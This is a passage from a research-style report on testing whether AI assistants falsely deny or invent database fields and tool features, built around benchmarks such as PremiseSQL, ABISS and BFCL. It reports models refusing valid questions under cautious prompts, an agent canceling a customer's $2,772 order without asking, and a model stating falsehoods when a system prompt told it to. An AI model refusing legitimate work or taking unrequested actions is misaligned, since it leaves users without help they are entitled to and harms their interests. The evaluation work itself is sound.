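SELECT id FROM invoices
WHERE status = 'sent' AND due_date < '2026-12-05'
```

The table has no column for late fees, so no query can find the average. If the model writes `late_fee_percent` into a query, the database returns an error. But a query for the average number of days overdue would run, and the customer might read the result as a percentage. *LatentRefusal* (2026) uses "hallucination" for a query that runs but doesn't match the question. It also points out that a schema can fill most of the prompt, while the only sign that a question has no answer may be one missing column.

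*ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems, recommends telling the user what is missing, as in "The database lacks information about administrative staff". An embedded assistant with a schema in its context must make nearly the same decision about a field. The parallel is imperfect because text-to-SQL queries typically only read data, and the model doesn't have to direct anyone to a menu or button.

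### Three prompts for the same questions

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, pairs each of 1,800 flawed questions with its original from Spider or BIRD, two public collections of text-to-SQL questions. For most pairs, GPT-5.1 rewrote the original to introduce a single flaw, and then another model and human reviewers discarded unsuitable rewrites. The nine types of flaw, with 200 questions each, include ambiguous wording, contradictory conditions, requests for forecasts and references to columns that don't exist.

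Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts:

- **Plain:** The model had to generate SQL to answer the question.
- **Warning:** The prompt added that the question "may contain errors" and that the model must assess its validity before answering.
- **Accusing:** The prompt told the model that the question was logically flawed and contained incorrect premises, and that it must examine them and explain the problem.

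The accusing prompt is true only of the flawed questions, so a reliable model would contradict it on the originals, which make up half of the cases. All three prompts allowed the model to return `null` instead of a query, so the format never required it to invent one.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers to the flawed questions, and their grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 2,160 answers. The averages for all 16 models were:

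| | Plain | Warning | Accusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions: model noticed a flaw | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
| Flawed questions: model identified the right flaw | 31.1% | 61.9% | 79.0% |
| Original questions: model wrote a query | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| Original questions: model judged them valid | Not asked | 82.6% | 32.1% |

All 16 models noticed more flaws under the accusing prompt than under the warning prompt, but they also wrote fewer queries for valid questions. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest of the three Qwen models tested, rejected almost every question under the accusing prompt, whether or not it was flawed. It noticed 96.8% of the flaws but wrote queries for only 0.4% of the valid questions.

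The accusing prompt is an extreme case, however. No sensible developer would tell an assistant that every user is mistaken, so the warning prompt is the better guide for a company deciding whether to add a cautious line to its instructions. As printed, the accusing prompt also omits the instruction to generate SQL, so some models may have written fewer queries because the prompt didn't ask for any. This can't explain the whole decline, since the models also judged two-thirds of the valid questions invalid.

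### What a warning costs

The models detected about twice as many flaws with the warning prompt as with the plain one, but the share of valid questions for which they wrote no query rose from 1.2% to 9.7%. The warning could still be worthwhile if most of the withheld queries would have been wrong. Lin and colleagues ran the queries for 1,726 of the original questions and compared the results with the correct ones. They found that 72.2% of the queries the models wrote were correct with each prompt. That share should have risen if the warning had mostly filtered out wrong queries.

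Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many real questions are flawed. In the benchmark, half of them are. Customers of an invoicing product probably ask about things that exist most of the time, so the same rate of false denial would affect many more questions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions are flawed. At the benchmark's rates, and counting a partial abstention as half, the models would make these errors:

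| Errors per 1,000 questions, 100 of them flawed | Plain | Warning | Accusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query written for a flawed question | 82 | 37 | 6 |
| No query written for a valid question | 11 | 87 | 429 |
| Total | 93 | 124 | 435 |

If an unsupported query and a needless refusal are equally harmful, the warning reduces total harm only when more than about 16% of questions are flawed. If an unsupported query is three times as harmful, the threshold is about 6%. A company can estimate its share of flawed questions from a sample of real ones before deciding whether to use the warning.

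Averages hide large differences between models, though, and some of them favor the optimists:

| Model | Noticed a flaw, plain | Noticed a flaw, warning | Query for a valid question, plain | Query for a valid question, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% | 70.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
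| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 99.2% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% | 89.8% | 93.8% | 45.5% |

With Gemini, the warning had almost no downside, and by the same calculation it would do more good than harm once about 1% of questions were flawed. With DeepSeek V3.2, that threshold is about 42%. Someone who looked only at the detection scores would choose DeepSeek and get an assistant that refused more than half of the valid questions. The false denials therefore depend on how a particular model responds to being asked to be careful, which a developer can learn only by testing it on valid questions too.

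### What false denials look like

In one valid question, the user asks for the most common first name. The database has a `person_name` column with full names but no column for first names. Under the warning prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 refused because there was no first-name field, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a query that took the first word of each name. An invoicing assistant would make DeepSeek's error if a customer asked for the "payment deadline" and it replied that no such field exists, although `due_date` holds that information.

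Another question is how many tweets people posted on Wednesday, and the table has a `Weekday` column. Under the accusing prompt, Qwen3.5-397B refused because the schema did not show whether the database stored the day's full name or an abbreviation. A model that has to find a fault can nearly always find this kind of uncertainty.

Even the plain prompt led to a few false denials. Asked when Rome hosted the Olympic Games, Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer because the city was not in the sample database rows it had seen. An assistant that has seen three invoices without a `note` could similarly conclude that invoices have no notes.

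To find out how models go wrong on flawed questions, Lin and colleagues had two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, classify 8,000 failures. Under the plain prompt, 81.0% of the failures involved an unsupported assumption. For example, when a user asked how many serious allergies a patient had, GPT-5.4 acknowledged that the database did not record severity but counted all the allergies anyway. Under the accusing prompt, the share of failures involving such assumptions fell to 31.1%.

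Misuse of the supplied material rose from 1.5% of failures under the plain prompt to 58.1% under the accusing one. This category includes denying that a table or column in the schema exists, and treating a few sample rows as the whole database. The number of these errors in the sample also rose, from about 67 among 4,587 failures to about 569 among 980. All of the questions were flawed, so a model could be right to reject a question and still give the user a false reason. For an embedded assistant, that could mean correctly declining to set a late fee but wrongly saying that the customer's invoices can't be edited.

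### A missing column and a missing part of the schema

Only two of the nine types of flaw closely resemble a request for a missing field. In one, the question contradicts the schema, for example when a user asks for an actor's email address but no table has email addresses. Under the warning prompt, models noticed 92.3% of these flaws. In the other, the question is valid, but Lin and colleagues removed 30% of the schema elements needed to answer it. Models noticed only 58.6% of these flaws and correctly identified 47.4%.

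The overall average under the warning prompt is therefore too low an estimate for an assistant that has the full schema. Ambiguous and unclear questions lower the average, with detection rates of 24.2% and 19.3%. But the breakdown by type covers only the warning prompt, so it doesn't show how often models would notice a missing column without a warning.

The contradictions resemble a request for `late_fee_percent` when the assistant has the complete invoice schema, while the questions with removed elements resemble a request for `due_date` when retrieval has returned only half of that schema. The 34-point gap suggests that supplying the whole schema helps more than instructing the model to detect what is missing from a partial one. Some of the gap may have other causes. Human reviewers had approved the contradictions as clear examples, but the questions with removed elements were not screened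 this way. The sources also differ, since 156 of the 200 contradictions came from Spider and 136 of the 200 questions with removed elements came from BIRD.

The benchmark also doesn't distinguish between a denial and an abstention. One user asks for the powers of Hunter Zolomon, a comic book character. The original database has them, but the reduced schema no longer links characters to powers. "I can't find powers in the schema I have" would be a correct answer, while "the database doesn't record powers" would be a false denial about the original database. Both answers would probably count as noticing the flaw.

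### Whether each generation improves

Under the plain prompt, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic noticed more flaws. OpenAI's results rose from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 31.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 38.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, although Luna and Sol are separate models within a generation, so these figures don't track successive versions of one model. Claude Opus improved from 28.1% in version 4.6 to 49.2% in version 5.5, the best result of any model under this prompt, but version 5.5 still missed just over half of the flaws.

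The picture looks different with the other prompts:

| Model | Noticed a flaw, plain | Noticed a flaw, warning | Judged valid questions valid, warning | Noticed a flaw, accusing | Judged valid questions valid, accusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1% | 70.2% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 90.6% | 93.2% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 57.9% | 84.9% | 89.9% | 44.1% |
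| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 87.0% | 85.3% | 57.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's 16-point lead over GPT-5.4 nearly disappears under the warning prompt, where the remaining difference could be due to chance, and reverses under the accusing prompt. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that progress depends on the prompt. But the reversal is partly good news, because both newer models noticed fewer flaws under the accusing prompt while correctly defending more of the valid questions, which suggests that they relied less on the prompt's false claim. Under the warning prompt, Opus 5.5 improved on its predecessor with both flawed and valid questions.

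Under the warning prompt, Opus 5.5 identified more flaws than Opus 4.6 but abstained no more often. It sometimes described the problem and then wrote a query anyway. If an application runs the query automatically, the description helps only if the application also shows it to the user.

Newer and larger models did not always do better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected fewer flaws than the older V3.2 under the plain prompt (24.7% versus 42.2%), though it refused far fewer valid questions under the warning prompt. Among the Qwen models, the smallest, with 35 billion parameters, detected the most flaws under both prompts. A more expensive version of the same model may therefore be no better at detecting a missing field.

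### Evidence from newer Claude models

PremiseSQL does not include Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, the latest of which came out on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Other tests of these models measure related behavior, with mixed results.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded honestly 84.8% of the time when a request called for a tool it didn't have, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Earlier models often made up both a tool call and its result. The gain over Opus 4.6 was smaller on questions with false premises, from 76.0% to 80.0%.

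Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models, and that it less often claimed to have finished a task when it hadn't. Both changes would help an assistant that has the current schema and makes calls on a user's behalf.

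But when Mythos 5.1 answered factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. So a newer model may become more reliable with a schema in its context but more willing to guess without one. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt instructing it to state low-harm falsehoods. If the invoicing company left an outdated statement in its instructions that `tax_region` does not exist, such a model might repeat it even with the correct schema in its context. The test, however, used claims that the model knew to be false, not outdated documentation.

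Newer models may also overcorrect. Anthropic found markedly less hallucination and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more responses with an excessively discouraging or dismissive tone. Such a tone is different from denying that a field exists, but a company concerned about false denials should watch for both.

Instructions can become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to review system prompts written for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and includes guidance for agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. A warning that was necessary for an older model could make its successor too cautious. The guide also suggests telling the model to be persistent if it stops before completing a task. In an embedded assistant, that instruction could discourage the model from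 telling users that the software lacks a feature. It may instead keep looking for a way to add a late fee that the software doesn't support. The developer could avoid this by stating that reporting an unsupported request counts as completing the task.

### When the user is sure of a wrong answer

A customer may dispute a correct denial by saying that a colleague uses `late_fee_percent` every week, or may begin with a confident plan that won't work. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to bad advice by adding a plausible but misleading suggestion to tasks from six existing benchmarks. The name comes from the "XY problem", in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of the underlying problem, Y.

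All five models' scores fell on nearly every benchmark. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of command-line tasks. The most relevant benchmark for an embedded assistant is τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. A simulated customer might claim, for example, that upgrading to business class would solve everything. Scores on τ²-bench fell by 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22.7% for GPT-5.5 and 37.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In this main test, the customers would drop the idea if the agent advised against it.

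In a harder version, the customers gave way only after a full explanation. This increased the loss in seven of nine comparisons, but by at most 4.8 percentage points. Most of the loss came from the initial suggestion, not from the customers' insistence.

The agents' main weakness was often a failure to speak up, not a failure to recognize the problem. In τ²-bench, the three Gemini models' reasoning showed disagreement with the customer in 92.1% of conversations on average. Yet in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they had recognized the flaw, they didn't tell the customer. Wu and colleagues therefore tried adding instructions for the agent. One gave a general warning that users might suggest steps based on false beliefs. Another named the exact bad suggestion and told the agent to ignore it, which is impossible in real use but shows roughly how much a prompt could achieve. The table gives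 the change in τ²-bench scores relative to the original tasks:

| Model | No added instruction | General warning | Bad suggestion named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.9% | −15.0% | −0.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −37.2% | −20.1% | −1.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −26.5% | −7.3% | −6.5% |

These results give more support than PremiseSQL's to the view that newer models and stricter instructions are enough. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted bad suggestions better than 3.5 Flash without help, and the general warning removed almost three-quarters of its remaining loss. On the command-line tasks, the warning removed more than half of the loss for all three models. But on a set of software bugs it made little difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss rose from 10.9% to 11.1%.

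A third instruction told agents to expect insistent customers and explain politely why their idea wouldn't work. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reduced the loss on airline tasks from 52.4% to 28.6%. It did not prevent a costly mistake in one retail conversation, where the customer asked to change the color of some T-shirts, then suggested canceling the order instead. The agent canceled the $2,772.44 order without asking why.

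Wu and colleagues tested these instructions only with users who were wrong, so their results don't show how often a warned agent would reject good advice. PremiseSQL gives reason to expect that it sometimes would. A customer who insists that `reminder_days` exists may be on version 3, and one who insists on `tax_region` may have upgraded that morning. An assistant instructed not to back down could then keep telling a customer who is right that they are wrong. When a user objects, the application should recheck the account's version and plan and search the matching schema, so that the model has fresh evidence to repeat or correct its answer.

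## How to test answers about things that do not exist

When an assistant says a feature doesn't exist and a customer disagrees, either may be right, so a company can't judge the assistant by how firmly it sticks to its answer. The company needs test questions with known answers. Public benchmarks rarely cover a company's own product, but software can generate such questions from the product's schemas.

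### Matched questions

Every question about a missing field should have a twin, which is the same request in a setting where the field exists. Lin and colleagues paired their database questions in a similar way, which keeps a model from scoring well by rejecting everything. For the invoicing product, the pairs might look like this:

| Case | Request | Schema in the test | Correct answer | Schema for the twin |
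|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Move the due date to 15 January | Version 4 without `due_date` | Your invoices have no due date field | Version 4, unaltered |
| Renamed | Move the due date to 15 January | Version 4 with `payment_deadline` instead | Change `payment_deadline` | Version 4, unaltered |
| Other version | Remind the customer three days early | Version 4 | Version 4 no longer has `reminder_days` | Version 3 |
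| Higher plan | Set the tax region to Ontario | Version 4, basic plan | The higher plan has `tax_region`, but yours does not | Version 4, higher plan |
| Never existed | Add a 2% late fee | Version 4 | No version has had a late fee field | An invented schema with `late_fee_percent` |

The twins also serve as the questions about real fields. The test should either include the software's other versions and plans in the context, so that the assistant can explain why a field is missing, or accept "I cannot tell why" as correct.

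The team should choose both common and rarely used fields from across the product, because models are least reliable on the rare ones. A script can then produce the pairs. For tool calls, the team also needs a stand-in server that follows each altered schema, because the real server would still accept `due_date`.

Some schemas should contradict the public documentation. If the company has published its API for years, a model may answer correctly from memory, and the test won't show whether it used the schema. An invented schema for invoices might rename `due_date` to `settle_by`, add a `late_fee_percent` field and remove `note`. An assistant that relied on memory would get all three wrong. The team should report these results separately, because they measure whether the model follows the schema it receives, not whether the application finds the right one.

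Each test case needs an answer key that software can read:

```json
{
  "request": "Add a 2% late fee to invoice 1041",
  "schema": "version 4, basic plan",
  "search": "complete",
  "answer_format": "tool_call",
  "element": "late_fee_percent",
  "element_exists": false,
  "finding": "never_existed",
  "other_ways": ["bill the fee on a separate invoice"],
  "twin": "late-fee-exists-01"
}
```

### When other fields still hold the answer

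A request can be possible even when the obvious field is missing. The invoicing product has no `days_overdue` field, but an assistant can work out how late invoice 1041 is from `due_date`, `status` and today's date. If the answer key marks this request as impossible, the test will penalize a helpful answer.

A question meant to be unanswerable can easily turn out to have an answer, as an early dataset shows. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made database questions unanswerable by deleting the columns they needed. In one example, a user asks for the total surface area of Asia and Europe, and the reference answer is that the database has no data on continents. But the table still lists each country's name, region and surface area, so a capable model could add up the right countries. DIN-SQL, an older system that the researchers tested, used the deleted column in 23 of 51 queries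 where the user had asked for its contents. That result is out of date, but deleting columns is still a useful way to create test questions.

Human review can miss questions that are wrongly labelled unanswerable. For *Query Carefully* (2025), Saxer, Aigner and colleagues compiled 80 questions about a cancer research database that were meant to be unanswerable. GPT-4o drafted the questions and the researchers reviewed them, but one could still be answered from another column.

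*ABISS*, the text-to-SQL benchmark, uses a stricter procedure. Language models generated its 7,145 questions about 22 databases, and the questions then had to pass ten checks. In one check, three large models tried to answer each supposedly unanswerable question, and the software discarded the question if any model succeeded. This removed 39.6% of the questions that reached that stage. Models also judged whether the attempts had succeeded, so some of the discarded questions may have been unanswerable. The three models failed to answer the questions that remained, but a person or another model might still be able to.

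A product team can adapt this check by giving several models the altered schema and asking them to achieve the user's goal by any means. A person should then review every apparent success. For doubtful cases, the team can borrow a strict rule from *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark about medical records. *SCARE* includes questions about plausible columns that don't exist, and it kept only those that three annotators independently placed in the intended category.

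The answer key should also have separate entries for whether the field exists and whether the user can reach their goal. The `other_ways` entry is for the second. For the overdue invoice, it would list the calculation from `due_date` and `status`, so the answer "There is no such field, but the invoice is 12 days late" would count as correct on both points.

### Tools that almost fit

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a broad benchmark of whether models call functions correctly and abstain when they should. Its irrelevance tests, the best-known tests of this kind for tool calls, give the model a request along with functions that can't fulfill it. The current version has 240 of these and another 884 in its "live" section, according to *bfcl v4*, part of the documentation for EvalScope, a tool that runs the benchmark. In one test, reproduced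 in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 meters and a height of 5 meters, but the only available function calculates body mass index from weight and height.

The model passes if it makes no function call. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), which follows BFCL's method, accepts either an explanation that the function is irrelevant or an ordinary text reply. It reports an average score of 80.2% for leading models and error rates of up to 37.5% for open ones. Accepting any text reply makes sense for the triangle question, because the model can work out the answer, 25 square meters, without a function. It is too lenient for an embedded assistant, because a reply that sent the user to a nonexistent "Late fees" menu would also pass. BFCL's irrelevance tests therefore measure whether the model makes unwanted calls,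 but not whether it correctly says that something does not exist.

The difficulty of such a test depends heavily on which wrong tools it offers. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined three fine-tuned models that made 17, 11 and 6 errors on the 240 items. In every error, the model called a function whose name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas.

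In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this effect directly. They wrote 5,050 cases in which the request supplied exactly the arguments a tool needed, but the tool served a different purpose. In one, the user asks whether a game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool looks up Nintendo Switch games by title and region. Five small open models called the wrong tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.16% when requests were paired with random tools. Adding more parameters that the request could fill raised the error rate to as much as 90.4%.

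Matching arguments appear to be a cause of these errors. When the researchers replaced one of the tool's parameters with one that the request didn't fill, wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Watt-Tool-8B. The main tests used 4B to 14B models without extended reasoning, so current models probably make fewer errors. A test with random tools could still make an assistant look much safer than it is.

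For the late fee, a good wrong tool would be `set_discount_percent`, which takes an invoice number and a percentage. The request supplies both, but the call would reduce the customer's bill instead of increasing it.

Other tests resemble an embedded assistant's work more closely. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) explains that BFCL includes longer conversations in which a necessary function is unavailable. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) describe two more benchmarks in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. When2Call makes the model choose between calling a tool, asking a question and declining. ToolBeHonest either removes a tool that the task requires or offers one that can't do the whole job.

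### Wording, insistence and failed searches

Users rarely phrase requests in the schema's terms, so tests should phrase each request in several ways. For the late fee, the user could name `late_fee_percent`, half remember it as "the late charge setting", describe only the goal, or assume the field exists and tell the assistant to set it. The twin needs the same variations, because an assistant may also deny that a real field exists when the user gets its name slightly wrong.

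In some conversations, the user should dispute the first answer, for example by saying that a colleague uses the field every week. About half of these users should be right, like a version 3 customer who insists on `reminder_days`. If they were all wrong, an assistant that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Simulated users can help, but those in ABISS don't change their minds or redirect the conversation. In a manual audit, two experts found the simulated users' style realistic in only 70.6% of replies. Objections from the company's own support conversations would be more realistic.

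The team should also make retrieval fail on purpose, in four ways:

- **Empty result:** The search returns nothing, although the schema contains the field.
- **Timeout:** The search reports an error.
- **Partial result:** The search returns two of the five invoice fields and labels the list incomplete.
- **Wrong version:** The search returns the version 3 schema for a version 4 customer.

After a timeout or partial result, the assistant should search again or abstain, even if the field doesn't exist. The team should count a denial as unsupported, because it would be correct only by luck. The assistant should also search again or abstain after an empty result, unless the search tool reports that it covered the complete schema. If that report is wrong, the error is the tool's fault, not the model's. The model can notice that a schema is from the wrong version only if the schema has a version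 label, so the team should test the model with and without the label.

### What to measure

One overall accuracy score would combine errors that harm users in different ways. The team should report these six measures separately:

| Measure | What to count | Scoring tool calls | Scoring prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention rate | Requests for a missing element where the assistant presents one as real | Code | Code for exact names, a judge for descriptions |
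| False denial rate | Requests for an existing element where the assistant denies it | Code | Judge |
| Abstention rate | Requests where the assistant declines to say whether the element exists | Code | Judge |
| Correct reason | Correct denials that give the right reason | Code | Judge |
| Correct version | Correct denials that name the right version and plan | Code | Usually code |
| Useful alternative | Correct denials that offer a working alternative, if one exists | Code for whether it works, a judge for whether it helps | Judge |

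Code can score denials and abstentions in tool calls only if the assistant has a structured way to report them, such as the `finding` field in `report_unsupported_request`. That field would also need to record the version and plan. The judge can be a person or another language model.

The team should report abstentions made when the assistant had complete evidence separately from those made after a failed search. A 10% abstention rate would be far too high if the assistant had the full schema, but far too low if most searches had failed. The team should also check for invented names in the matching requests about things that do exist, since an assistant asked to change `due_date` could send the server a made-up field such as `payment_date`.

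Prose and tool calls need separate tests because a model that makes nothing up in one can still make things up in the other. Usman used code to score JSON answers and a model to judge prose. The team should run each test with the format rules that the product enforces.

Detecting a problem is also easier than explaining it. On the harder of the two ABISS datasets, the best model correctly classified questions as answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable 70.5% of the time, but identified the specific category only 59.1% of the time. Across eight open models, explanations were correct 67.5% of the time when the models relied on their own diagnosis and 87.6% when the researchers supplied the right category. An assistant may therefore explain a missing field much better if the lookup tool also returns why the field is missing.

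A judge should have the answer key and schema in its context, so that it doesn't fill gaps from its own memory. Even then, it will be more reliable on some measures than others. Lin and colleagues measured agreement between their two judge models using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.97 for whether a model had withheld a query, but 0.86 for whether it had identified the right type of flaw. In *PluginEval* (2026), three people reviewed a judge's decisions on 300 function-calling tests. They confirmed every missed or unnecessary call that the judge had reported, but only 88% to 93% of the wrong arguments.

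People should therefore spend most of their checking time on reasons and alternatives. They should also check the answer key, because in a small sample, two experts found only 78.1% of ABISS's reference explanations accurate. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more thorough audit of BFCL and three other benchmarks, in which people read the full record of a test and decide whether the user got what they wanted. A product team could do the same with a sample of passed and failed tests.

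### How often a denial is correct

Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions, 50 about fields that don't exist and 950 about real ones. The assistant correctly says that 90% of the missing fields don't exist, but it says the same about 5% of the real ones. That makes 45 correct denials and 47.5 false ones, so when the assistant tells a customer that a field doesn't exist, it is right only 49% of the time.

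The general formula uses *m* for the share of questions about missing fields, *d* for the share of missing fields that the assistant denies and *f* for its false denial rate:

```
share of denials that are correct = m·d / (m·d + (1 − m)·f)
```

The same assistant can look reliable or unreliable depending on *m*:

| Questions about missing fields | Correct denials per 1,000 questions | False denials per 1,000 questions | Share of denials that are correct |
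|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

In a test built from matched pairs, about half of the questions are flawed, but the share may be much lower in real use. Half were flawed in the test by Lin and colleagues, and 80% of the questions that models judged invalid under the warning prompt were in fact flawed. If only 5% of the questions had been flawed and the models' error rates had stayed the same, that figure would have been 17%.

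The team should therefore measure the two error rates on the matched questions, estimate *m* from real conversations and put all three into the formula. Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic. That figure includes ambiguous questions, so the share about missing fields was probably lower.

When most questions concern real fields, preventing false denials does far more to make a denial trustworthy than catching the last few missing fields. If *m* and *f* are both 5%, raising *d* from 90% to 100% increases the share of denials that are correct only from 49% to 51%. Keeping *d* at 90% and lowering *f* to 1% increases it to 83%.

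### How many questions to ask

An assistant can pass every trial in a test and still have an error rate above zero. If it wrongly denied the existence of 1% of real fields, the chance of seeing no false denials in 300 independent trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. After 300 trials without an error, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a 1% rate, 10,000 customer questions a month about real fields would produce about 100 false denials.

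The two calculations together show how large the test should be. Suppose the company wants 95% of denials to be correct when 5% of questions concern missing fields and the assistant denies 90% of those. The false denial rate must be below about 0.25%. To show that it is that low, the team needs about 1,200 trials on real fields with no false denials. It should therefore add many ordinary questions about real fields to the matched pairs.

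The trials must also be independent. Ten wordings for each of 30 fields make 300 questions, but if the assistant tends to get all ten wordings of a field right or wrong together, the result is closer to 30 trials. If the assistant made no errors, the upper limit on its error rate would then be about 10%, not 1%. Testing more fields is usually more informative than adding more wordings.

Small tests are better for finding weaknesses than for proving reliability. Query Carefully has only ten questions in each of its eight categories, so a perfect score in one category would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. Large differences between categories are still informative. With the best prompt, Llama 3.3 detected nearly all questions about missing columns, half of those about missing values and 30% of those where several columns could fit. Missing values are harder to detect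 because a schema lists columns but not their contents.

The best prompt in that study also contained examples of answerable and unanswerable questions. It raised overall detection from 37% with written rules alone to nearly 80%. But the unanswerable examples came from the same set of 80 questions used for testing, with only the current test question left out, so similarities between questions may have inflated the score. A product team should keep its test questions out of the assistant's instructions and training data.

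### When to run the test again

The team should repeat the test whenever the product, the model, the instructions or the search system changes. After a product release, the script should generate a new answer key from the new schemas, because a feature missing from version 4 may exist in version 5. If only the model changes, the team should keep the questions and schemas the same so that any difference in the results comes from the model. If the product and the model change at once, the team can also run the old model on the new schemas to separate the two effects.

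Using the same questions also lets the team compare models one question at a time. Suppose the new model gets 12 questions wrong that the old model got right, and 3 right that the old model got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time. The team should look at what those 12 questions have in common before switching models.

If the company fine-tunes its own model, it should also test the model on other products' tools. Kovalenko and Redchych found that standard refusals in public training data taught a small model to stop calling tools. Its accuracy on one part of BFCL fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, although its results on the researchers' own tasks looked perfect. Removing the refusals from the training data raised the score to 84.8%.

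BFCL is convenient for this purpose because a team can run selected categories on a new model, according to the software instructions in Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. However, the software counts skipped categories as zero in the summary scores, so a partial run can make a model look much worse than it is. The overall score is also a poor guide to unwanted calls, since hallucination makes up only 10% of it in EvalScope's formula. The team should compare the irrelevance results directly, along with the results for categories in which the model should make a call.
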